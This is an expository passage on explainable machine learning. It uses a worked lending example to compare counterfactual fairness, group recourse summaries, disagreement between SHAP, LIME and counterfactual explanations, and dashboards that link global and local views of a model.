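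Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations stating which features affect which others. Suppose that landlords turn members of group B away, and that this shortens their stays by five years, the average difference between the groups. The calculation for B1 has three steps:

1. Work out her personal circumstances from the facts. Her stay of one year equals a personal component of six years minus the five that she lost because of her group.
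2. Change her group to A, which removes the loss.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. She now has six years at her address, scores 43 and gets the loan.

Under this causal model, the lending rule is not counterfactually fair. B4 would also have got a loan as a member of group A, while A1 and A4 would have lost theirs as members of group B. The model is crude, since it would give A2 a stay of minus one year. The counterfactual concerns one person in two situations, so it differs from comparing A1 with B1, who are two people with their own histories.

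Kusner and colleagues also give an example in which using the protected attribute makes a model fairer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A car insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race, even though it doesn't use race. In a simple linear version, adding race to the model solves the problem, because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

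A lender could similarly credit every member of group B with five extra years. It would then approve three applicants from each group, and both groups would have an average score of 42. Equal approval rates satisfy demographic parity, which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues is generally much the same as counterfactual fairness. The correction also requires the lender to score people differently by group, which rules protecting the attribute may forbid.

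The verdict depends on the causal model. If the groups' stays differ only because the lender advertised to newcomers from group B, changing B1's group would leave her stay at one year, and the rule would pass. The eight applications are consistent with both causal models. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar objection, that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. The regulator can't make that choice by examining the lender's model and needs evidence about housing.

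### Turning one case into a count

B1's case suggests that the lender rejects people from group B whom it would have approved if their stay had been longer, but one case can't show how often this happens. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistics are better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias, so the regulator should turn the pattern into a condition a program can check on every record.

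Here the condition could be that a rejected applicant would get the loan if their years at address matched those of their counterpart in the other group.

| Rejected applicant | Score | Score with the counterpart's years | Decision changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 33 | 43 | yes |
| B2 | 21 | 27 | no |
| B4 | 32 | 44 | yes |
| A2 | 27 | 21 | no |

The condition holds for two of the three rejections in group B and for none in group A. It also corrects the impression from B1's case, since B2 would have been rejected even with A2's time at address. The regulator can now say that time at address decided two of group B's four applications, which is more precise than saying that the lender disadvantages newcomers.

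Real datasets rarely contain exact counterparts, so the regulator could instead set every rejected applicant's stay to six years, the average in group A, which produces the same count here. The regulator should also write down the condition before counting, and count on records other than those that suggested it, because someone who opens enough cases will find a pattern that fits them by chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues similarly advise checking a SHAP pattern from a single prediction against the global values or an average effect.

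### Summarising counterfactuals for groups

The same check can cover the advice that the model's decisions imply. The regulator wants to know what rejected people in each group would have to change, rather than see one counterfactual for B1.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) summarizes how people can reverse a model's decisions as a list of rules. Its method, AReS, groups the rules by subgroup, such as foreign workers. Each rule gives a person's current situation and the change that should reverse the decision. The algorithm searches for a short list of rules that work when people follow them, apply to many people and require easy changes.

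To decide which changes are easy, they propose asking experts to compare features two at a time. If experts say in three cases out of four that income is harder to change than debt, income's cost is higher than debt's by ln 3, or about 1.1. But in their experiments they generated the comparisons at random, so the reported costs do not reflect what real people find difficult.

Rawal and Lakkaraju also tested whether people could spot bias in a model they had built to make members of one race change twice as many features as others. They showed 21 participants either the AReS summary or averages of individual counterfactuals. With AReS, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly, compared with 20% and 0% with the averages. AReS had a smaller advantage in a follow-up with a logistic regression, where 88.9% noticed the bias with either kind of explanation. The first model was itself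 a set of two-level rules, which probably favoured AReS.

When people need different changes, a rule that sets the same change for everyone will be more than some need or too little for others. In the lending example, the rejected applicants in group B need income rises of 0.58, 0.67 and 1.58. If the summary recommends a rise of 1.58, that is enough for all three but nearly three times what B1 needs. If it recommends 0.67, that is not enough for B2.

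Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, avoid this by fixing only the direction of the change for a group and letting its size vary from person to person. For group B, the direction could be "more income" and the summary would show the three sizes, with an average of 0.94. They compared their method with AReS on several kinds of model. The results for neural networks were:

| Dataset | AReS: people covered | AReS: time | GLOBE-CE: people covered | GLOBE-CE: time |
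|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% | 101 s | 66% | 7 s |
| German Credit | 73% | 2,712 s | 85% | 2 s |
| Credit card default | 7% | 7,984 s | 98.5% | 4 s |
| Home equity loans | 5% | 9,999 s | 93% | 5 s |

AReS did worst on the last two datasets, which have many continuous features that it must split into ranges. Its average cost there was still lower than GLOBE-CE's, 1.0 against 1.3 and 4.3, probably because it covered only the people who were easiest to help. Average costs are therefore hard to interpret without the share of people covered.

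Newer methods divide people into subgroups and look for changes that suit each subgroup. Furman and colleagues tested two, GLANCE and T-CREx, alongside AReS and GLOBE-CE. On the Adult census data, the AReS recommendations worked for only 17% of people. GLANCE and GLOBE-CE worked for nearly everyone across the datasets. T-CREx found closer and more plausible changes when it found any, but its success rate was very low. With GLANCE, however, a change chosen for the middle of a subgroup pushed people at the edges towards unusual combinations of features.

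### Comparing recourse between groups

A regulator may be tempted to use these summaries as a fairness test, on the reasoning that the group that needs the larger change is worse off. For income, the lending example gives this result:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income rise needed, rejected applicants only | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Income rise needed, all members (0 if approved) | 0.27 | 0.71 |

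Among rejected applicants, group B looks better off than group A. Over all members, it needs a rise more than two and a half times as large as group A's. The two rows differ because the lender's decisions determine who is in the first one. B1 and B4 were narrowly rejected, which lowers group B's average. Their counterparts A1 and A4 got loans, so group A's average for rejected applicants excludes them. A group's average recourse can therefore look better when the lender rejects more of its borderline applicants.

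Comparing applicants with the same outcome avoids this mistake. A2 and B2 are the only pair in which both applicants failed. A2 needs an income rise of 1.08, while B2 needs 1.58.

Other measures of recourse have the same flaw if they cover only rejected people. Ezzeddine and colleagues use *equal effectiveness*, which here would mean that the same change works equally well for both groups, and *equal choice of recourse*, which means that both groups have a similar number of changes that work. Either an income rise of 1 or another four years at the address would get loans for two of the three rejected applicants in group B, but for nobody in group A, because A2 would reach only 39. On both measures the lender seems to favour group B.

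Ley and colleagues built a model with a similar conflict for a user study. Its rules were stricter for women than for men, yet rejected men faced a higher cost on average. About 90% of the rejected women lacked only healthcare cover, at a cost of 1, and already met the rule that would have cost them 3. About 90% of the rejected men had cover but failed the men's version of that rule, at a cost of 2. If the remaining 10% of each group had the opposite problem, the average cost would be 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men.

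Of the eight participants who used AReS on this model, seven said that its recourse was biased, but none described the bias correctly. Of the eight who used GLOBE-CE, which also shows how many people each rule applies to, seven described it correctly. Ley and colleagues counted a bias against men as the correct answer because they define recourse bias by average cost. A regulator who looked only at average cost would miss that a woman must do more than a man in the same position to get a favorable decision.

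The comparison also needs the smallest change for each person. Ley and colleagues show that a tool can report a bias that does not exist, or miss one that does, if it finds an unnecessarily large change for one group or finds changes for only a few of that group's members. Rawal and Lakkaraju accept that AReS can make both mistakes, particularly for groups with few records. They recommend running it several times with different settings and investigating any apparent violation before acting on it.

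Even if the figures are exact, comparing them assumes that a given change is equally hard for everyone. If employers pay group B less for the same work, an income rise of 0.58 may take B1 longer to achieve than it would someone in group A. Neither the model nor the applications contain that information.

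## When the explanations disagree

The regulator has two explanations of B1's rejection that seem to conflict. Her income has a SHAP value of 0, yet a higher income is the smallest change that would have got her the loan. Both explanations are correct. When explanations seem to conflict, an auditor has to find out whether the methods address different questions, ran with different settings, or relied on the model's outputs for unrealistic applicants.

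### Distance from the average and distance from the cut-off

SHAP compares B1 with the average applicant. Her income is exactly average, so its SHAP value would be 0 whatever weight the model gave it. The counterfactual compares her score with the cut-off, and a small rise in income would close the 7-point gap.

The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead readers about how increasing a feature would change the score. B1's debt has a value of +1, but owing more would lower her score. Her years at address have a value of −5, but a longer stay would raise it.

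*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference with two terms. A feature is *necessary* for a prediction to the extent that changing it alone can reverse the prediction. It is *sufficient* to the extent that the prediction stays the same however the other features change.

| B1's feature | SHAP value | Can changing it alone get her the loan? | Does keeping it fixed guarantee a rejection? |
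|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | yes | no |
| Debt | +1 | no | no |
| Years at address | −5 | yes | no |

SHAP gives debt a larger attribution than income, although debt is the only feature that cannot reverse the decision by itself. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) measures necessity and sufficiency for sets of features as well as single ones. That would help B1, because clearing her debt does reverse the decision if she also stays another year.

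Mothilal and colleagues turned the terms into measurements with the help of counterfactual tools:

- necessity = the share of requested counterfactuals that a tool finds when only this feature may change
- sufficiency = the share it finds when every feature may change − the share it finds when this feature must stay fixed

The study used LIME and SHAP to explain 200 test cases from each of three datasets, then measured the necessity and sufficiency of the three top-ranked features. On German Credit, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing all the features outside the top three together gave a necessity of almost 100%. Sufficiency was near 0 on both German Credit and the Adult census data. Results differed on LendingClub, a set of loan records, because it includes a loan grade that the lending company assigns. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of cases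 and SHAP for 73%, and changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual. Even there, sufficiency stayed below 20%.

The German Credit comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets one feature against 17. But changing all three top features at once also failed for some applicants. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, so the rankings carry some information, but they are still a poor basis for telling applicants what to change.

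The choice of explanation method can also affect whether a model seems fair. Mothilal and colleagues examined a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features, of which 200 record patients' complaints and nine are demographic. The importance scores from LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. The model would seem fair under LIME alone, because LIME gave more weight to complaints. SHAP and the counterfactuals gave more weight to demographic features, which include race and gender. These may be legitimate signals in medicine, but an auditor who had run only LIME might not have asked whether the model's use of them was justified.

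### The reference sample and the output

B1's SHAP values depend on the reference sample, the cases the method compares her with. Every row below uses the same model.

| Reference sample | Average score | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants | 37 | 0 | +1 | −5 |
| Approved applicants | 45.75 | −6 | +2.25 | −9 |
| Rejected applicants | 28.25 | +6 | −0.25 | −1 |
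| Group A | 42 | 0 | +1 | −10 |
| Group B | 32 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Each row answers a reasonable question. If B1 wants to know why she did worse than people who got loans, the second row suits her best, and it lists her income as a reason. The last row would be a bad choice for an audit. It compares B1 only with her own group, so her explanation leaves out the feature behind the whole gap between the groups.

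Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this dependence is a fault only when an analyst doesn't state the reference or presents the values as the only correct ones. That seems right, but comparing B1 with the approved applicants is still different from comparing B1 with the cut-off. The second row divides up 12.75 points, while B1 needs only 7 to reach the cut-off.

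The choice of output also matters. If SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, it divides among the features the 50-percentage-point gap between B1's approval rate (0%) and the average (50%). With all eight applicants as the reference, income gets −19 points, debt 0 and years at address −31. Income now counts against her, so part of the original conflict arose because one method explained a score and the other a decision.

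Even the way an analyst represents a feature can change its SHAP value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and replaced the exact values of a continuous feature with ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in some settings up to 94% had a large change in SHAP values without a change of class. The feature rankings barely changed. Analysts can therefore be more confident in a ranking that survives such a change than in the size of any one SHAP value.

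### Applications that nobody has made

In the lending data, every applicant with an income of 4 has a debt of 10, and every other applicant has a debt of 4 or 5. The usual SHAP calculation and the partial dependence plot ignore this relationship and combine one applicant's income with another's debt. To draw the plot for income, an analyst sets all eight incomes to 2, then 3, then 4. Half of the 24 resulting applications have an income and a debt that never occur together in the data.

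To see how much this can matter, suppose the lender used the same formula with two extra rules:

- if debt is below 7, any income above 3 counts as 3
- if debt is above 7, any income counts as 4

A model made of decision trees could plausibly learn something like this, because in the data every applicant with low debt has an income of 3 or less and every applicant with high debt has an income of 4. All eight applicants would keep their scores, but the explanations would change.

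| | Original formula | With the extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| PDP at incomes of 2, 3 and 4 | 25, 37, 49 | 31, 40, 40 |
| B1's SHAP value for income | 0 | +3 |
| B1's SHAP value for debt | +1 | −2 |
| B1's SHAP value for years at address | −5 | −5 |
| B1's score with an income of 4 | 45 | 33 |

Under the extra rules, a higher income would not help B1, and her debt would count against her. The eight scores do not show which model the lender uses.

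One response is to change how SHAP fills in the unknown features. The usual *interventional* version draws on every reference case. The *conditional* version averages only over cases that share the applicant's known values. When only B1's debt of 5 is known, the interventional average under the original formula is 38. The conditional average is 31, the mean score of the four applicants who owe 5.

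| B1's SHAP values, original formula | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +1 | −5 |
| Conditional | +4.5 | −2 | −6.5 |

Debt now lowers B1's score, because people who owe 5 tend to have low incomes. The conditional version can also assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores. If the analyst adds group membership to the data, that feature gets a value of about −2.5 for B1, since members of group B have lower scores on average. That value is the wrong answer to a question about what the formula uses, but it is a useful warning for an auditor looking for proxies.

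The conditional version also needs enough similar cases. B1 is the only applicant with an income of 3 and one year at the address, so one of the averages in the calculation contains only her own score. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are equal when features are independent but can otherwise differ greatly, so a SHAP value means little unless the analyst says which version it is. For tabular models, they recommend reporting the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

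*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) are an alternative to the partial dependence plot. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the model's output at the upper end minus its output at the lower end, leaving the other features alone.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

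ALE changes each applicant's income only within its own interval, so it stays closer to real applications. Under the extra rules, six applicants have incomes from 2 to 3. The ALE curve rises by 12 points over that interval, which matches the increase the model gives each of them. The partial dependence plot rises by only 9 because it includes invented applicants with an income of 2 and a debt of 10, whose scores don't depend on income.

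ALE has weaknesses too. Each part of the curve describes different people, so it doesn't show B1 what would happen if her income rose to 4. Narrow intervals need many cases, and with only eight applicants the last interval still requires a prediction for an income of 3 with a debt of 10. Like the partial dependence plot, ALE is an average, so it can hide interactions.

A simpler remedy is to treat correlated features as one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving credit to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. If income and debt count as one feature, their interventional SHAP value for B1 is +1 with or without the extra rules, because the calculation then uses only pairs that occur in the data. But B1 no longer learns which of the two mattered.

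### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

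The team turned these criteria into measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the fraction of their top k features that two explanations share. They then compared six methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has 20 features instead of seven.

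They also showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7%. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with the person's own intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% without a principled approach therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

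The measured disagreement is harder to interpret because the six methods do not all calculate the same thing. One method, the gradient, gives the rate at which the output changes as a feature rises. For B1, the gradients are 12 for income, −1 for debt and 2 for years at address, while the SHAP values are 0, +1 and −5. The signs for debt and years are opposite, and the rank correlation between the two lists is −0.5. By the 2022 measures, this is severe disagreement, even though the model is simple enough to work out by hand. Sarpong and Commey also object that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree.

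Later work found that explanations can disagree even when the method is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP values from different models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of such pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8% had none in common. On the Adult census data, a tree-based model and a logistic regression differed in this way for 99.5% of 200 people who got the same prediction from both. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one model gave identical values, so the differences came from the models. Explanations of B1 under the formula and under the extra rules differ for the same reason. A bank that replaces its model may therefore give customers new reasons for unchanged decisions.

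### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

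SHAP has both. Suppose that a user must decide from a SHAP value whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output near one applicant. *Specificity* is the chance of recognising a rise and *sensitivity* the chance of recognising a fall, each for the least favourable model. For models flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks are, the theorem states:

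specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than guessing at how a model responds near the applicant, because the values also depend on how the model treats reference cases far from her. Two models can respond in opposite ways near her and still give her the same SHAP value.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each explanation method could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

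The theorem does not cover linear models, for which the SHAP values do reveal the weights. Dividing B1's SHAP value for years by her distance from the average gives −5 ÷ (1 − 3.5) = 2, the correct weight. But her income is exactly average, so the same calculation for income gives 0 ÷ 0. A single SHAP value is therefore not always enough to recover a weight, even in a linear model.

Most of the regulator's earlier steps are still valid. Splitting the gap between groups by feature requires only completeness. Individual curves and counterfactuals come from running the model on changed applications, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 queries would find more than 90% of the models that respond noticeably to a small change, with no false alarms. The example assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.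 Advice based on SHAP values alone, such as "improve the features with negative values", is no longer justified.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases more than the prediction alone does. Without a limit on the model's complexity, counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions, and SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees. Both become informative with such a limit, for example on the depth of the trees. They also show that these results hold for any finite number of explanations.

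B1's counterfactual is therefore true of B1 but guarantees nothing about B4, so the regulator still needs the count over every record.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between explanation methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, though not that the model is correct or fair. Their tool shows TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME next to rules extracted from the same random forest.

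On German Credit, all three attribution methods linked long loans and large amounts to bad risk, and the rules generally supported this. The methods also agreed on the effect of applicants' other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. The tool counts how many rules mention a range of values, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues note that a rule that rarely applies counts as much as one that often does. The rules may therefore be wrong here, but agreement among the three methods doesn't prove that they are.

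TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME are not independent checks on each other. The first two both estimate SHAP values, and all three change inputs without checking whether the result resembles a real case. If the model behaves oddly for unrealistic applications, all three can be wrong together. Under the extra lending rules, B1's SHAP value and the partial dependence plot both show her income adding 3 points, but both depend on the model's scores for applicants who do not exist, such as one with an income of 3 and a debt of 10.

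A majority vote has the same weakness. In an earlier study of fishing vessels, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026, *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*) found that a straight path counted as evidence against forward movement in TreeSHAP, but in favour of it in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules. They thought the majority result was more physically plausible and suggested that TreeSHAP had picked up a complex interaction. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP should match if they use the same output, reference sample and version, so opposite signs are a reason to check the settings first. The model itself can also be physically wrong, and then the implausible explanation would be the accurate one.

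*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Agreement between explanations of such a model therefore partly reflects the training objective. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) instead merges LIME and SHAP into one explanation, giving more weight to the features they share. The merged number is hard to interpret because it combines a local slope with a distance from the average.

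A model's owner can also manipulate its explanations, as Günther and colleagues note, so a regulator should not rely only on explanations the owner supplies.

### Settling a dispute

Sarpong and Commey propose checking the settings before calling two methods inconsistent. Combined with the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, this gives a procedure in five steps:

1. **State the dispute as a change to an application.** "Is income important?" has several correct answers. "Would B1 get the loan with an income of 3.58?" has one.
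2. **Explain the same output.** Use the score for every method or the decision for every method, with the features in the same form.
3. **Use the same reference sample and the same version of SHAP.**
4. **Repeat each method with more samples and another random seed.** If its answer moves as much as the gap between the methods, the dispute may be noise.
5. **Make the disputed change and run the model.** Use real cases where possible, and otherwise changes that keep the application realistic.

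For B1's years at address, the last step needs no invented data, because A1 is a real case of the disputed change.

Her income is harder, because no applicant with a debt of 5 earns more than 3. Both models can still score her at a higher income. At 3.58, she scores 40 under the original formula and gets the loan, but stays at 33 under the extra rules. A realistic test would raise her income to 4 and her debt to 10, like B3's. She then scores 40 under either model and gets the loan.

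The extra rules would therefore reject B1 with an income of 4 and a debt of 5, but approve B1 with the same income and a debt of 10. No lender would want that, and a regulator who found it should ask how many borrowers with high incomes and low debts were in the training data.

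## Interfaces for moving between the whole model and single cases

The regulator has so far moved between the whole model, the two groups and B1 by reading small tables. With a hundred thousand applications they would need software, and they could lose track of the question each time the screen changed. After studying B1's record, they might return to a chart of all applicants and not see where B1 lies on it, or not notice that the chart now covers different people.

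### What has to survive a change of level

The best-known rule for such software comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose *The Eyes Have It* (1996) advises designers to give an overview first, then let people zoom and filter, and show details on demand. In the lending example, the regulator could start from the global SHAP importance, filter for rejected applicants with an income of 3, and then open B1. The rule covers only moving from the whole model to a single case. Shneiderman's full list of tasks also includes seeing how items relate to one another and keeping a history of one's actions, which are useful for moving back to the whole model.

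The simplest aid is a set of *linked views*, which are charts that share one selection. When the regulator picks B1 in a table, every chart on the screen marks her. On the partial dependence plot for years at address, the line is at 32 at one year, and B1 is one point above it at 33. A1, at six years, is also one point above the line, at 43. The regulator can see that the two applicants differ only in their position along the line, and that the cut-off of 40 lies between them.

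A filter should also carry over from one view to the next. If the regulator filters for rejected applicants with an income of 3, only B1 and B4 remain. Their average absolute SHAP values are 0 for income, 1.5 for debt and 6 for years at address. If the software drops the filter when the regulator opens the feature ranking, the ranking will cover all eight applicants and put income first, although income has a SHAP value of 0 for both B1 and B4.

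Showing only the filtered figures is risky too. Group A's average score is higher than group B's at every income, by 6 points at an income of 2, by 11 at 3 and by 12 at 4. The extra points carry applicants over the cut-off only at an income of 3, where the lender approved both applicants from group A and neither from group B. At incomes of 2 and 4, it made the same decisions for both groups. A regulator who saw only the decisions at each income might conclude that the problem concerns middle incomes. Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Drill-Down*, call such mistakes the drill-down fallacy, in which analysts take a local difference for a causal one. Keeping the overall figures next to the filtered ones would make the mistake less likely.

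Zheng and colleagues study charts of data rather than explanations of models, but people lose their place in both for the same reasons. Analysts who have drilled down several levels have to switch often between views, and they lose the context for the details. Zheng and colleagues therefore want software to show the steps taken so far and the active filters, and to let people return to an earlier step or follow several branches at once.

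In an audit, a record of the path also shows how many cases the regulator opened before finding one that fitted the suspicion. In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) made such tracking part of a framework for explaining and improving models, but the system they built includes only some of the framework's monitoring functions. For SHAP values, the record should include the reference sample, because B1's values depend on it.

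### Four dashboards

modelStudio, the dashboard that implements the grammar of explanations from Baniecki and colleagues, does all its work in advance. One command computes explanations of the data, the model and a set of chosen cases, and writes them to a single web page that works without a server. Drop-down lists change the case or the feature. A user can go from B1's SHAP values to her individual curve for years at address, and from there to the partial dependence plot. But the page cannot run the model, so the user can open only the cases that the analyst included and cannot score a changed application.

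Google's What-If Tool, by contrast, runs the model while the user works. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues designed it for people who want to probe a model with very little programming (*The What-If Tool*, 2019). A user can edit a case and see the new prediction, compare models or subsets of the data, and calculate several measures of group fairness. The tool can also find the most similar case in the data that received a different prediction. For B1 that case is A1, so one click would take the regulator from a single rejection to the matched pair. Baniecki and colleagues think the tool's elaborate interface is a barrier for non-technical users.

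Hohman, Head and colleagues built Gamut (2019) for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. These models need no post-hoc calculation, because the explanation of a case is the height of each curve at that case's values. Gamut links a display of the curves to a breakdown of single predictions and a table of cases. The lending score is a generalised additive model, so selecting B1 would mark the point at one year on the curve for years at address, where the height relative to the average is −5. The local and global explanations can't contradict each other, but a bank with a random forest would need another tool. Gamut was a prototype for studying how data scientists work, and 12 of them tried it.

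The fourth dashboard, explainerdashboard, works with many common types of model, including large sets of decision trees. An analyst builds an "explainer" from the model and a test dataset, and can save it to a file for the dashboard to load. The dashboard has separate tabs for feature importance, each feature's contribution to a single prediction, what-if changes, SHAP dependence plots, interactions and individual trees.

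The analyst who builds the explainer can also set the reference sample and choose whether SHAP explains a probability or its log-odds. These settings change the values everyone else sees, so the dashboard should display them next to the chart.

Baniecki and colleagues compared eight such tools on six properties, including whether each explains both single cases and the whole model and whether it produces its explanations automatically. Only the What-If Tool, modelStudio and Arena, a newer tool from modelStudio's research group, had all six. None of the properties covers whether a selection or filter carries over from one view to another, so a regulator using a tool with all six could still have to redo it after switching views.

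A dashboard used for regular audits also needs to keep working as other software changes. explainerdashboard is in active development. Version 0.5.2, from January 2026, added support for new versions of the software it depends on, and pepy.tech's *explainerdashboard* page already lists version 0.5.8. modelStudio still works and passed all its automatic checks in August 2026, but its developers seem to have stopped adding to it. R Observatory's *modelStudio* page dates the last release to February 2023 and the last activity in the code repository to August 2023.

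### Why SHAP values are expensive

Whether a dashboard can calculate an explanation on request depends on the cost. Scoring a changed application takes one run of the model. A partial dependence plot with 20 points for 100,000 applicants takes two million runs. SHAP values can take far more, because the formula needs the model's average output for every possible set of known features. Three features form 2³ = 8 sets, and with eight reference cases that makes 64 runs to explain B1. Every further feature doubles the number of sets. For p features and n reference cases:

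runs per applicant = 2^p × n

The table assumes 100 reference cases and a computer that scores a million applications a second.

| Features | Sets | Time to explain one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | less than a millisecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 seconds |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 3,600 years |

KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the feature sets and estimates the SHAP values with a weighted regression. By default, it uses about 2,150 sets for 50 features, which would take 0.2 seconds for one applicant and six hours for 100,000. Because of sampling error, two runs can give slightly different values.

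TreeSHAP gets exact values quickly by using the structure of decision trees. A leaf at the end of six splits depends on at most six features, so the other 44 can't affect whether an applicant ends up there. Instead of trying one set of features at a time, the algorithm goes down each tree once and keeps track of what share of all the sets would lead to each leaf. It then adds up the values from all the trees, which works because the SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of their SHAP values. The number of steps for one applicant grows with

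trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, this is 230,400, however many features the data have.

TreeSHAP works only for tree-based models. Its original version fills in unknown features using the number of training cases that went each way at every split, rather than a separate reference sample, so its values can differ from KernelSHAP's.

Storing the results is less demanding than calculating them, but it still takes space. For 100,000 applicants and 50 features, the five million SHAP values take up about 40 megabytes at the usual precision. Storing an interaction value for every pair of features for each applicant would take about two gigabytes. The explainerdashboard documentation warns that large datasets can use a lot of memory.

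An analyst can save time and memory by explaining only a random sample of, say, 1,000 applicants, which is enough to rank features over all applicants. But if the regulator filters for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, only about ten cases remain. The software should show how many cases are behind each chart and explain more cases when there are too few.

### Showing a case against the overall pattern

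Linked views are most useful when the global chart shows what is normal for a given value of a feature. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* describes SHAPRap, a 2021 prototype for people with little technical knowledge. It has a table of loan requests in which the colour of each cell shows how much that detail raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Box plots above the table show how much each value of each feature contributed to earlier predictions. The wider the box, the more the value's effect depends on the applicant's other features.

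SHAPRap marks a contribution with an orange warning if it is far outside the usual range, more than 1.5 times the box's height beyond the edge of the box. When the user points at the warning, the interface highlights other unusual contributions in the same request, since those features may be interacting. Pointing at any element shows a short explanation generated from a template.

These warnings would not help the regulator with B1. In an additive model like the lender's, every box shrinks to a line and no case is unusual. A proxy that affects everyone in a group in the same way will look normal on such a display. The warnings are better for finding interactions or errors in the data.

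Chromik tested SHAPRap with 16 people recruited online, who played private lenders on a crowd-lending platform. The model used seven features from a set of 614 loan requests. After exploring the interface for 10 to 15 minutes, participants rated their own understanding and then predicted the model's output for six requests with the help of the global view. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered most, and six of those predicted better than random guessing. Another six participants did worse than random guessing. Several found the display overwhelming at first but liked the simple texts, and one asked for a summary of each request and of the whole model. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether linking global and local explanations helped.

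Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, link the levels in both directions. Their tool is for neural networks that classify time series, such as readings from a sensor on a machine. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate an attribution for every case. A series of 500 readings gets 500 scores, one for each reading.
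2. Reduce each set of scores to two numbers, so that every case becomes a dot on a map. Cases that the model classifies for similar reasons should lie close together.
3. Open one dot, look at its attribution, and change the series by hand or let the tool find a counterfactual.
4. Calculate the attribution of the changed series and place it on the same map.

The last step is to place a single case back in the global view. In the lending example, the regulator could plot the applicants by their SHAP values for income and years at address. B1 would be at (0, −5) and A1 at (0, +5). If the regulator changed B1's years at address to six, her dot would move to A1's position.

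Such a map loses little information with three features but a lot with 500 readings, when distances on the map may reflect the reduction method more than the model. Schlegel and colleagues therefore offer several reduction methods. They support the design with expert feedback and three use cases, which show that an analyst can find explanations for misclassified series but not how often those explanations are right.

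### Asking questions in words

All these interfaces require the user to know which chart answers the question. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets people type the question instead and answers it in three stages.

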